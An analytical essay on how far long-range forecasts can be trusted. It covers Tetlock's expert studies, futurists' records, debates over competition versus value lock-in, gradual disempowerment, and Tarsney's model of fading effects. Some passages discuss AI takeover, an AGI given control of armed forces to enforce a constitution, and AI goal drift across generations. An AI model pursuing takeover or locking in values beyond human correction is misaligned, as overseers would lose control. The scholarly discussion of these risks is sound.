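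At five years, the nuclear experts did no better than someone who always predicted no change. At 25 years, their score was half that of the better rule. On average, they gave a 72 per cent chance to countries that went on to test a weapon within 25 years and 9 per cent to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52 and 13 per cent. When experts put a country's chance above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for non-experts.

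The border experts did no better than the non-experts. Both groups beat the simple rules, but by less on longer-range forecasts. Their error score was about a third lower than the better rule's at ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25 years.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because the engineering of a bomb is much better understood than the causes of secession. This seems plausible. They quote a forecaster who in 1997 thought that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

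The results are less precise than they look. The statistical tests for nuclear weapons use 126 combinations of country and period. Only ten had a positive outcome, five from Pakistan and the rest from India and North Korea. Pakistan tested its weapons in response to India's tests, so the experts' advantage depends on something like two episodes. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points. About 65 per cent of their answers were zero.

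Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose easy questions to give forecasters a chance. The questions were about things that change slowly, with change in between 5 and 25 per cent of cases over 25 years. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures how well the forecasters ranked the countries. For a randomly chosen pair of countries, one that went nuclear and one that did not, the specialists' 25-year forecasts put them in the right order about 97 per cent of the time. The generalists' forecasts did so 89 per cent of the time, so the task can't have been very hard.

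### Adding up risk

Most forecasters who started with a five-year risk of 10 per cent or higher raised their estimates too little for longer periods, although they knew that risk accumulates. A constant risk that comes to 10 per cent over five years comes to 41 per cent over 25. The nuclear experts came closest to the right calculation. The error matters more at longer range. Over the 274 years to 2300, the same constant risk would reach 99.7 per cent, so someone who raises a five-year estimate only a little could be badly wrong.

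Constant risk is an assumption. Forecasters might have had good reason to think that a country's danger would pass, although Tetlock and colleagues doubt that this was true of the period they studied.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war. The nuclear experts put it at 5 per cent within ten years and 11 per cent within 25, while the others said 13 and 18 per cent. No war occurred, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). With only one outcome to judge by, nobody can tell whether the experts understood the danger better or gave a lower number and were lucky. Both groups put the chance of nuclear war by 2097 at about 40 per cent.

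Tetlock and colleagues estimated accuracy over longer periods by fitting curves to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extending them. On these curves, soon after 50 years, border forecasts become no better than answering "50 per cent" to every question, while the nuclear experts' forecasts remain better than that for a century. Answering 50 per cent is a very low standard, though. It always scores 0.25, and predicting no change beat it even at 25 years. Three data points are also too few to show how quickly accuracy declines over a century.

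### A hundred innovations by 2000

Long-range forecasts of technology are more common than those of politics, but nearly all lack probabilities. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely in the last third of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight reviewers grade the list, and they judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. The forecasts about computers and communications did best, which Albright links to falling costs that made further innovation cheaper and let more people contribute.

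Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, accepts Albright's method and concludes that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident. He takes "very likely" to mean a probability of 90 to 95 per cent. If they had given every item that probability and 45 of the hundred had come true, their Brier score would have been between 0.45 and 0.50. They could have got a better score, 0.25, by giving every item a 50 per cent chance.

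Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, is more forgiving. He notes that people often get 40 to 50 per cent of their interesting predictions right, and argues that being too confident is a separate fault from having nothing useful to say. He has a point, because a list of a hundred predicted innovations is better than no list if 45 arrive and most of those were hard to foresee. But a reader in 1967 had no way of knowing which 45 to believe, and Kahn and Wiener expressed the same confidence in all hundred.

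Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, studied earlier predictions by Americans. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Expertise in the subject made no difference to accuracy, and general technical expertise made little or none. People predicted new technologies significantly better than the effects of those technologies. This is a reason to doubt forecasts of society in 2300, which are mostly about effects.

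### Three science-fiction writers

Karnofsky wanted to test people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for having been right. He asked Arb Research, a small research firm, to grade the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of science fiction. Arb gathered about a third of their non-fiction, extracted the predictions about technology and hired contractors to help grade them. The table shows the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky excludes ambiguous cases and near misses from his calculation of the share that were right, and the last column counts them all as wrong.

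| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right | Share right, strictest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would study documents and read passages from books on a phone screen, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein did much worse on difficult predictions. Arb's graders rated the difficulty of each prediction by how far it departed from what people already believed. They could settle 17 of Heinlein's difficult predictions, and only one was right. Some of his correct predictions were very safe, such as that there would be no time travel.

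Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, judges the three writers' predictions to be not great but not terrible. Karnofsky calls their record "fine" and expects today's AI forecasts to be better, because today's forecasters do more research, weigh objections and state probabilities. The three writers don't seem to have put much work into their predictions. But more work doesn't guarantee more accuracy, and Wise's finding about expertise is a reason for some caution about Karnofsky's expectation.

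Arb's figures support Wise's finding that predictions about a technology are more accurate than predictions about its effects. The three writers were right on 51 per cent of the settled predictions that concerned only what technology would be able to do, and on 35 per cent of those about how it would interact with the economy or culture, with all three doing worse on the second kind.

### How grading turns 86 per cent into 7

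Other graders have been much harsher. One critic went through Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that none had a good record. Of those with enough clear predictions to grade, Patrick Dixon was right 10 per cent of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7 per cent and Michio Kaku 3 per cent.

Part of the difference comes from which forecasters were chosen. Kurzweil expected rapid exponential progress in almost everything, and in 2001 he predicted that within ten years medical advances would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Asimov and Clarke made some bold predictions too, but Clarke was often right because he expected progress to be unexciting.

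The critic also graded more strictly, counting a prediction as wrong unless it came true as written. This explains little of the gap, because counting every doubtful case in Arb's data as wrong lowers Asimov's share of correct predictions by only about nine percentage points and Heinlein's by three. The critic agreed that all three writers would still score well above the futurists.

Vague predictions are a bigger problem. Arb's graders marked as correct a passage saying that people "may well" make full use of the computer's ability to encourage creativity. The critic would have left it out, since a statement about what may well happen can hardly be false. Most of the three writers' predictions also had no clear date. Arb usually assigned these the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions, so its figures are a poor guide to how accuracy changes as forecasts look further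 ahead.

Kurzweil's measured accuracy depends heavily on who grades his predictions. He has claimed that 86 per cent of them were right, and his business associate Peter Diamandis repeated the claim in an article that pointed to a list of predictions. The critic graded that list and found that 4 of the 59 predictions that could be scored were right, or 7 of 62 on a more generous reading. Volunteers who separately graded Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 found about as many true as false, according to Karnofsky. Among his 1999 predictions about 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. His predictions seemed to be less accurate further into the future, although those for 2019 may also have been bolder.

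The economist Bryan Caplan, who criticised Hanson's growth forecast for ems, reports winning all 23 of his settled bets. He mostly bets against people who expect something dramatic. For example, he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and won by a month. Winning such bets takes good judgement about which claims are foolish, but it gives little idea of what the future will be like, and a forecaster who always bets against dramatic change will miss the most important one.

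The critic thought detailed knowledge separated good forecasters from bad ones. The critic's best examples were people in the software industry, including Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who understood early how important web browsers would become. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem because the critic chose them from memory, already believing these people had been right. Tetlock's results suggest that the value of expertise depends on the subject.

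### Population and AI

Population should be one of the easier things to forecast, at least over a few decades. Open Philanthropy's list of old forecasts includes one from 1980 that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4 per cent too high. Extending the peak growth rate of the late 1960s, 2.1 per cent a year, would have given 6.9 billion.

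The error of 4 per cent is small partly because most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1975. The 1980 forecast overestimated population growth by roughly a tenth. This is only one forecast, and errors for individual countries can be much larger than for the world, where they partly cancel out.

For later dates, the UN's revisions give some idea of the uncertainty. Between 2004 and 2024, its medium projection for 2100 rose by 12 per cent, from 9.1 to 10.2 billion people. The later projection may turn out to be the less accurate one, but at least one of the two must be off by half a billion people or more.

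Forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. Moravec's dates for robots were too early, while the two to four centuries that Hanson inferred from his informal survey now look much too long. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, years earlier than the typical superforecaster or specialist had predicted in a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute.

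The mistake about an Olympiad medal after three years shows that a good record on ordinary political questions is not enough to get the pace of AI right, though it does not show that the forecasters who made it are wrong about 2100. Moving every AI forecast earlier would not correct for such mistakes, because it would have made Moravec's forecast worse.

### Ten thousand years under New Mexico

Institutions sometimes have to plan for periods that no track record covers. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant stores waste from America's nuclear weapons programme in a salt bed deep under New Mexico, and its planners had to consider the next 10,000 years. One of their main worries was that people who had forgotten about the waste might drill into it by accident.

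In about 1990 Sandia National Laboratories, which was assessing the site, recruited four teams of four experts from the natural and social sciences. The teams described possible future societies, gave probabilities for them, and estimated how likely people were to dig, tunnel or drill into the store without knowing what was there. They thought much would depend on population, technology, and whether governments kept control of the site and people kept records of it. Other experts then designed markers to warn people away, including huge earthworks and messages in several languages.

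When the Environmental Protection Agency set its criteria for approving the store in 1996, it told the planners to assume that society would stay much as it was, and to base the rate of future drilling on the previous hundred years. In effect, it replaced a forecast with a projection. Hardly anyone believes that society will stay the same for 10,000 years, but the approach was probably sensible because it let engineers check whether a design was safe under a stated assumption, without relying on a probability about the year 12,000 that nobody can check.

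### A good record before the transition

Tetlock's nuclear experts succeeded partly because what they knew stayed relevant for 25 years. Governments still feared their neighbours, allies still offered protection, and enriching uranium was still difficult. If digital replicators displaced genes and human culture, some of these regularities might disappear. For example, the reasons for building a bomb might change, although the physics of uranium would stay the same.

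A test over a few decades would also tend to reward forecasters who ignored the transition. If its true chance were 0.5 per cent a year, the chance over 25 years would be about 12 per cent, so 88 per cent of such tests would end without a transition. In those cases, a forecaster who had given it no chance would get a perfect score of 0 on that question, while one who had correctly said 12 per cent would score 0.014. By 2300 the chance would be about 75 per cent. If the transition had happened by then, a forecaster who had given it no chance would score 1, while one who had said 75 per cent would score 0.06.

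## Whether competition or deliberate choice will shape the outcome

Several forecasts of the far future depend on competition continuing. Hanson assumes in his frontier models that no single authority controls the colonists, and Hendrycks assumes that firms and nations keep competing. Both forecasts would fail if people, or the AI systems they build, could stop competing and settle on a future they wanted.

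### Minds that do nothing but work

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom argued that although evolution has produced increasingly complex and intelligent creatures, it isn't guaranteed to keep producing creatures with lives worth living. He gave two scenarios in which, under unchecked competition, it would not.

In one scenario, people buy more and more of their thinking from specialised programs. Someone who can buy arithmetic from a company doesn't need to know any, and the same becomes true of language and eventually of decisions about her own life. Each purchase makes her more competitive, but in the end no conscious experience is left. In the other scenario, employers can copy minds, and the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, love and art helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but the most profitable workers to copy might be ones who never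 stop for such things. Bostrom feared a future of "non-stop high-intensity drudgery".

Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* compares these scenarios to an experiment in which Spiegelman kept moving virus RNA to fresh dishes of raw materials, where the strands that copied themselves fastest came to dominate. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 chemical letters to 220, because it no longer needed to do anything except reproduce. This shows how thoroughly selection can remove a trait that uses resources but is no longer useful, but not that love or consciousness is such a trait. The RNA could lose so much only because Spiegelman supplied everything else it needed, so the comparison fits the outsourcing scenario, in which other companies supply what a mind has lost, better than the drudgery scenario.

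Bostrom concluded that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could reliably prevent such outcomes. Suppose half the world's wealth belongs to people who reinvest all their returns, and the other half to art lovers who spend a tenth of theirs on art. If the first group's wealth grows at 2 per cent a year and the art lovers' at 1.8 per cent, the art lovers will own about 12 per cent of the total after a thousand years and less than a hundredth of one per cent after five thousand. They keep getting richer but have less and less influence over the world's future. A country that banned total reinvestment would fall behind in the same way, but a power with authority over every competitor could ban or tax it everywhere.

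A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system. Sotala doubts that any of these would work and expects humanity to vanish eventually, though he doesn't explain in detail why a singleton would fail.

### A change that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi asks how likely an "evolutionary future" is, meaning one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could still be good. A world with plenty of competition doesn't count as an evolutionary future if someone set up the competition on purpose, as governments do with markets and elections.

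His main historical example is farming. Farmers could get more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers could, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. After thousands of years, nearly everyone lived by farming, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Individuals made choices throughout, but nobody could have chosen the overall result, because Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across the world.

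According to Assadi, competition could have a lasting effect in two ways. If technology eventually stops improving, whatever is most competitive at that point may stay dominant indefinitely. Or competition may change what the leading actors want, so that even if they later manage to stop competing, they will choose a future their ancestors would have rejected.

Many modern practices look uncompetitive, which seems to be evidence against competition shaping the outcome. For example, Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He gives two reasons to expect the freedom to keep such practices to be temporary. First, people can keep uncompetitive habits while they live far above subsistence, but their surplus wealth may disappear if wealth stops growing while population keeps rising. Second, technology has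 changed too fast for selection to remove uncompetitive practices. A rare practice with a growth advantage of 1 per cent a year can take over a thousand years to become the majority, and the industrial era has lasted only about 250. This is a good reason not to treat the past two centuries as strong evidence that deliberate choice will prevail over competition in the long run.

### Three possible escapes

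Assadi thinks an evolutionary future is hard to avoid without a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack.

A world government could form by agreement or conquest. Conquest might become possible if one country's growth sped up before anyone else's. Britain went from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent to 95 per cent. A country that alone could block nuclear missiles might conquer the world without such growth. No state has ever ruled the whole world, though the growth of human societies from small bands to superpowers might suggest that a world state comes next. A world government would also have to last, and Assadi points out that even one that survived for a million years would cover only a small part of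 the time for which Earth can support life.

Independent parties sometimes solve such problems without a government over them. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licences, dividing the sea into numbered spots and drawing lots for them. Each boat moved along one spot a day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Countries also agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. These cases are encouraging, but the fishers could watch one another's boats, and no country had to give up a decisive military advantage to protect the ozone layer.

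Harder bargains tend to fail because the parties know different things or can't make promises that bind them. If two countries agree that one of them has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they could divide the disputed territory in that proportion and avoid fighting. But the stronger country can't prove it won't use its gains to demand more. Technology might help. Countries could place large deposits with an independent body and forfeit them if they broke the agreement, or jointly build robots to enforce it.

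But they would have to trust the robots. In 2015, entrants in a programming contest had to write software that appeared to inspect nuclear warheads honestly but cheated. The winning program could mistake an object with very little nuclear material for a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling fakes. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid this problem by showing one another their code. Assadi replies that if these systems resemble today's, their code may be about as opaque to them as our brains are to us.

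Coordination would also be easier if people came to want the same things, perhaps because greater wealth gave them less reason to fight or because better evidence settled political disputes. Assadi treats both only as possibilities, since even people's tendency to value each extra dollar less as they get richer is a feature of present human psychology and could change.

A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary, because groups could ignore their rivals and still survive. The people of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Distance in space might eventually protect civilisations in a similar way, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another.

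### Multiplying the chances of failure

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three escapes fail, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Assadi doesn't supply figures of his own, but the table shows what the formula gives if all three probabilities are the same.

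| Chance that each escape fails | Lower bound on an evolutionary future |
|---|---|
| 90% | 73% |
| 70% | 34% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 21% | 0.9% |

The bound falls below 1 per cent if someone gives each escape about a 79 per cent chance of working, even after the earlier ones have failed. Assadi slightly overstates the case in saying that dismissing an evolutionary future takes a specific set of highly confident beliefs, since 79 per cent isn't extreme confidence. But a world that had failed to form a government or make strong agreements would probably be quarrelsome, so 79 per cent seems optimistic for the remaining escape. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of a world government can dismiss an evolutionary future without considering the other two escapes, provided that the government uses its power to restrain competition. If it doesn't, an evolutionary future could still happen, so the formula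 gives only a minimum probability for one.

The minimum assumes that competition wins whenever all three escapes fail. If it wins in only 80 per cent of such cases, the minimum falls from 34 per cent to 27. The formula also assumes that humanity survives long enough for an evolutionary future to occur. Assadi says to multiply the result by the chance of avoiding both extinction and a seizure of power by uncontrolled AI. If there is a 20 per cent chance that one of these happens first, the minimum falls from 27 per cent to 22.

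Treating AI takeover like extinction makes sense for a paper about whether humanity will choose its future, but a forecaster also wants to know what happens after the takeover. AI systems might compete with one another for millions of years, or one of them might become a singleton. Digital replicators could therefore dominate either kind of future, and the formula doesn't show which is more likely.

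### Copying values without errors

The case for lasting choice starts from the claim that AI would remove the main reasons nobody has yet fixed the future. Rulers die, their successors disagree with them, and written instructions lose some of their meaning. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in "AGI and Lock-In" that AGI could preserve detailed values in digital form and enforce them for an extremely long time. Lock-in means fixing values or institutions so that they persist. Under the paper's definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in when most of the real uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run disappears.

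The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), explains how a dominant power might do this with a constitution:

1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give it control of the police and army, or make sure that all military and police AI systems obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of the AGI in several places.
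4. From time to time, reload the original and use it to check whether the working versions have drifted.

He compares the last step to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton about the American constitution instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

Copying is the easy part. Suppose there are nine copies at separate sites, each site has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in a given year, and the AGI replaces any lost copies at the end of each year. The chance of losing all nine in the same year is 10⁻¹⁸, or about one in a billion over a billion years. This assumes that the sites fail independently, which they would not in a world war or if an enemy attacked them all at once.

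Perfect copies also don't guarantee that the constitution will still make sense. A rule that protects "persons" might not help decide how to treat a mind that has merged with three others. The original AGI could give an opinion, but its makers never considered the question, and every copy would preserve their mistakes. The scheme also depends on someone being able to give an AGI the intended goals.

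MacAskill describes other ways values could last. Digital people wouldn't age, and a dictator could fill the government and the army with copies of himself. Parents or governments might design their successors to agree with them. People might alter their own minds so they could never give up a religion or a political party. In a follow-up post, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he adds that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely, and any later trade would depend heavily on the initial division.

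He uses the term "persistent path-dependence" rather than "lock-in" because "lock-in" suggests that nobody could change course. A ruler who could change her mind at any time, but doesn't for a million years, has much the same effect as one who can't. The term covers outcomes that could easily have gone differently, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably affect how good the future is.

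A regime might become permanent even if it does not start that way. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one, and calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a world government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in its first decade. If the risk stays the same every decade, the government has about a 6 per cent chance of lasting 274 years and almost no chance of lasting a thousand. If it uses each decade to halve the risk for the next, it has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. The result depends on whether the risk keeps falling, and past governments give little reason to expect that, though MacAskill would reply that they lacked the technology.

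He himself expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread, to fall by about a third this century, which would leave most of the uncertainty in place in 2100. He expects most of that drop to come from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Karnofsky has also argued that lock-in could happen this century, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

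### Competing now and choosing later

Deliberate choice might also shape the outcome even if no one stops the competition. Shulman, in his blog post on Locusts and Eudaimonians, and Paul Christiano, in a 2013 post, suggested that agents with long-term goals could compete ruthlessly for as long as necessary, then pursue what they valued once they were safe from rivals. A colonist who wants to fill the galaxy with music and one who wants only to spread would do nearly the same things while expanding, so competition would hardly favor one over the other.

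This argument undermines Bostrom's two scenarios, because his art lovers lose only because they spend on art too early. If they waited, they would grow as fast as anyone else. The argument also undermines the claim that selection must eventually produce agents who care only about reproduction. Selection acts on what agents do, so it can't remove a goal that doesn't yet affect their behaviour.

Brian Tomasik was more sceptical in "The Future of Darwinism", also from 2013, and there are at least two good reasons for doubt. Assadi notes that people might have to give up present consumption for benefits far in the future, and it is uncertain whether they would. They would also have to remember why they were waiting. If 1 per cent of a patient group permanently abandoned the plan in each generation, only about 5 per cent would still hold it after 300 generations, even if dropping it brought no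 advantage. Error-corrected copying could prevent this loss, so the patience argument is much stronger for digital minds than for human families.

Those who put off enjoying what they have won must also be able to stop waiting at some point. If defence never becomes much easier than attack, anyone who stops competing to enjoy their gains will lose them to someone who is still competing.

### Descendants who change their minds

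In *AI is Acceleration*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that most worries about AI are worries about the future in general, which AI would only bring sooner. Throughout history, descendants have become more capable than their living ancestors, have won most conflicts with them and have changed their own values even when the ancestors disapproved. He expects AI systems to do the same, since people will make them and they will inherit many human features. He says ancestors would need "unprecedented powers" over their descendants to prevent this.

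The trend is long and consistent, but every case in it comes from a world in which parents died and could only partly shape their children's minds. MacAskill's essay largely lists the unprecedented powers that Hanson mentions. It compares history to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably but always ends with the ball in a single slot. So the two men mainly disagree about whether anyone will gain and use these powers, and more examples of children defying their parents would not settle that.

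Hanson also thinks that choice has already held off competition in a large part of life. When capitalism made work more regimented, many people feared that the rest of life would follow, but they spent much of their new wealth on keeping love, friendship and parenting free of that regimentation. He expects selection to reach these areas eventually, perhaps sooner if AI workers earn only what it costs to run them. This resembles Assadi's point about wealth above subsistence. If a surplus pays for people's freedom to choose, they may lose that freedom when the surplus runs out.

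### Losing influence a little at a time

People could lose the ability to shape the long-run future before they decide what they want it to be. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence economies, cultures and states partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need them. For example, a government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI replaces human labour and thought, people's votes and purchases will count for less, and these systems will have less reason to serve people. According to the group's summary of the paper, this could happen through small improvements in AI, without any AI systems coordinating to seize power.

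The conference version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), adds that losses in one area could cause losses in another. Companies that no longer need workers might use their money to influence politics and culture, and the resulting laws and attitudes might make it easier to replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become effectively irreversible, which would be a kind of lock-in that nobody chose.

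Jan Kulveit has since concentrated on culture. In *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, he describes cultural evolution running on AI as an existential risk. The title refers to a prophecy that the dead would return and drive out the British. Many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle because of it in 1856 and 1857, and tens of thousands starved. Ideas that ruin the people who hold them tend to spread less far, because the believers die or change their minds. This protection would weaken if AI systems did most of the remembering and repeating, because an idea that was disastrous for people could still spread among AI systems.

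This is a plausible way for digital replicators to displace human culture without displacing humans, but the evidence for it is thin. A reader of the Xhosa essay complained that writing on gradual disempowerment stays very abstract, and that the concrete mechanisms are either unconvincing or already well known. A reply gave a simple example in which a set of ideas convinces everyone to upload their minds and the human species ends. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the theory requires institutions to serve people reasonably well now, since otherwise AI has less to take away. It is fair to ask for measurements of this, though people could still lose whatever influence they have.

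### What each view makes predictable

If competition continues, a forecaster may be able to work out how the winners will behave without knowing who they are or how they began, at least where success depends on something she can calculate, such as the speed of a colony ship. Someone who gives each of Assadi's escapes a 70 per cent chance of failing should therefore take such forecasts fairly seriously, while allowing for mistakes about what competition favours.

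Lock-in would make the future much easier to forecast once it had happened, but much harder to forecast beforehand. A forecaster who knew the constitution of a stable world government could predict what that government would protect in a million years. In 2026, she would have to guess which group will win, what it will want and whether its plan will work. She couldn't infer from general reasoning about fitness whether the constitution will protect wilderness, a religion or one family's descendants.

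Both sides could also be partly right. If competition shapes values for two centuries and someone then locks them in, a forecaster would need to know which values competition had favoured by then. Gradual disempowerment might also end in such a lock-in, with AI systems or the institutions that run them making the final choice.

Researchers could gather some of the evidence that would help decide between these views by letting AI systems train their own successors for many generations and measuring how far their goals drift. If each generation lost one part in ten thousand of the original goals, about 90 per cent would survive a thousand generations, but at a loss of one part in a thousand, only about 37 per cent would. Low drift would support MacAskill's view, especially if it held when drifting gave a system a competitive advantage, while high drift that nobody could detect or reverse would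 support Hanson's.

Treaties would provide evidence about coordination if countries gave up a large military or economic advantage and inspectors could confirm this. Agreements that require little sacrifice provide much weaker evidence. For defence, the useful evidence is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a defender who spends a given amount, and whether that ratio stays stable as weapons improve.

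Economists could test the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment by comparing firms that keep people in charge of important decisions with similar firms that don't. Kulveit's account would look much stronger if the firms without human control grew faster for many years and governments came to get most of their revenue from AI instead of from people's work. It would look weaker if voters in such countries could still raise taxes on AI companies, shut some of them down and get the public services they asked for.

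## Whether long-run forecasts can guide decisions

A long-run forecast helps someone decide only if it shows that one of their options leads to a better future than another. Karnofsky is almost certainly right that the economy can't grow by 2 per cent a year for 8,200 years, but that is no reason for a finance minister to change a budget. The difference between the options also has to last, because a benefit that disappears within fifty years is no reason to think about 2300.

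### How effects wash out

An act's effects may fade, as when a later government repeals a law, or they may cancel, if the good and bad side effects are equally large as far as anyone can tell. Either way, the act's influence on the distant future "washes out". This is most awkward for longtermists, who think that what people ought to do depends mainly on how it affects the far future.

The clearest treatment of fading is by Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Suppose someone brings about an improvement worth v a year, and events that would erase its effect occur at a yearly rate r. The chance that the improvement still makes a difference after t years is e^(−rt). Adding up the expected benefit over all future years gives

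∫ v e^(−rt) dt = v/r.

If r is 1 per cent, the total equals 100 years of benefit, and if r is 0.1 per cent, it equals 1,000 years. Discounting in estimates of the social cost of carbon has the same mathematical form.

An action can stop making a difference even if its result is never reversed. If one campaign abolishes a cruel practice that another would have abolished thirty years later, the practice stays abolished, but the first campaign made a difference for only thirty years. Tarsney counts in r both events that reverse a result and events that would have produced it anyway. He suggests that preventing extinction may therefore be worth more than reforming institutions or values, because later generations can more easily undo a reform or achieve it on their own.

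Nobody knows r. As with the yearly chance of a transition, the lowest plausible rate contributes most to the average. If r is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, the average is 550 years of benefit, because the higher rate gives 100 years and the lower gives 1,000.

### A million dollars and the year 3022

Tarsney's fuller model compares two ways to spend $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would save about 333 lives, which he counts as 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on extinction risks would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in 3022, when his "far future" begins.

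To estimate the size of this effect, he supposes that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise that chance by one percentage point. That effort would take about 10¹⁶ hours of work. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He deliberately chose a very low figure to bias the estimate against longtermism.

If civilisation stays on Earth and produces six billion years of healthy life annually, the research grant is worth 0.00012 years of healthy life for each year that its effect lasts. The effect would have to last about 83 million years for the grant to match the health programmes.

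The grant is worth much more if people settle other stars. Tarsney assumes that they spread outwards from the year 3022 at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people at each star. The number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time. Cutting r to a tenth makes an effect last ten times as long and cover up to a thousand times as many stars, which can multiply the total by 10,000. The table gives the value of the grant as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

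| Yearly rate r | Civilisation stays on Earth | Civilisation settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.1% | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.01% | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.001% | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 0.0001% | 0.012 | 47 million |

If humanity settles space, the grant is the better choice as long as r, the annual rate of events that would erase its effects, is below about 0.0135 per cent, or one event every 7,400 years on average. Tarsney finds a rate this low plausible but far from obvious.

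Allowing for uncertainty makes the grant look even better. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a one in a thousand chance that r is 0.0001 per cent. The grant is then worth 47 times as much as the health programmes. If there is also a one in a million chance that settlers surround each star with computers running the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy lives, the grant is worth more than 100 billion times as much.

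Tarsney is uneasy about this because the grant's advantage might depend on a combination of assumptions with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, and many people doubt that anyone should act on such a small chance. He concludes that the case for longtermism holds for people who maximise expected value and don't mind bets on tiny probabilities. For everyone else, it may depend on how optimistic they are about the probabilities. He also sees some reason for longtermists to think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

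More generous assumptions remove much of the difficulty. If a $1 million grant could raise the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and civilisation on Earth became a hundred times as valuable as today's, the grant would be the better choice even without space travel, provided r was below about 0.6 per cent.

### What a transition does to the sum

A software takeover could be one more event that erases earlier effects. Suppose ordinary politics would erase a reform at a rate of 0.1 per cent a year, so that its benefits would last 1,000 years on average. If there is also a 2 per cent yearly chance of a transition that makes the reform irrelevant, the combined rate is 2.1 per cent, and the average falls to about 48 years. A transition would probably make changes to school curricula or pension rules irrelevant in this way. The chance of a transition reduces the value of such reforms just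 as it reduces the weight of a forecast that assumes no transition.

The transition could instead be a moment whose outcome persists. Let h be its yearly chance, s the chance that an effect survives it, and r′ the yearly rate of erasing events afterwards. The expected total is then

v/(r + h) + [h/(r + h)] × s × v/r′.

Suppose the reform has only a 1 per cent chance of surviving the transition, but the world afterwards is so stable that r′ is 0.001 per cent. The years before the transition still contribute 48 years of benefit, but the years after it contribute 952. If r′ stays at 0.1 per cent, the years after the transition contribute fewer than 10. So the value of trying to influence the transition depends heavily on whether the world becomes more stable afterwards. MacAskill's account of lock-in is a reason to think it might, but Hanson's account of descendants who reject their ancestors'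 values is a reason to doubt it.

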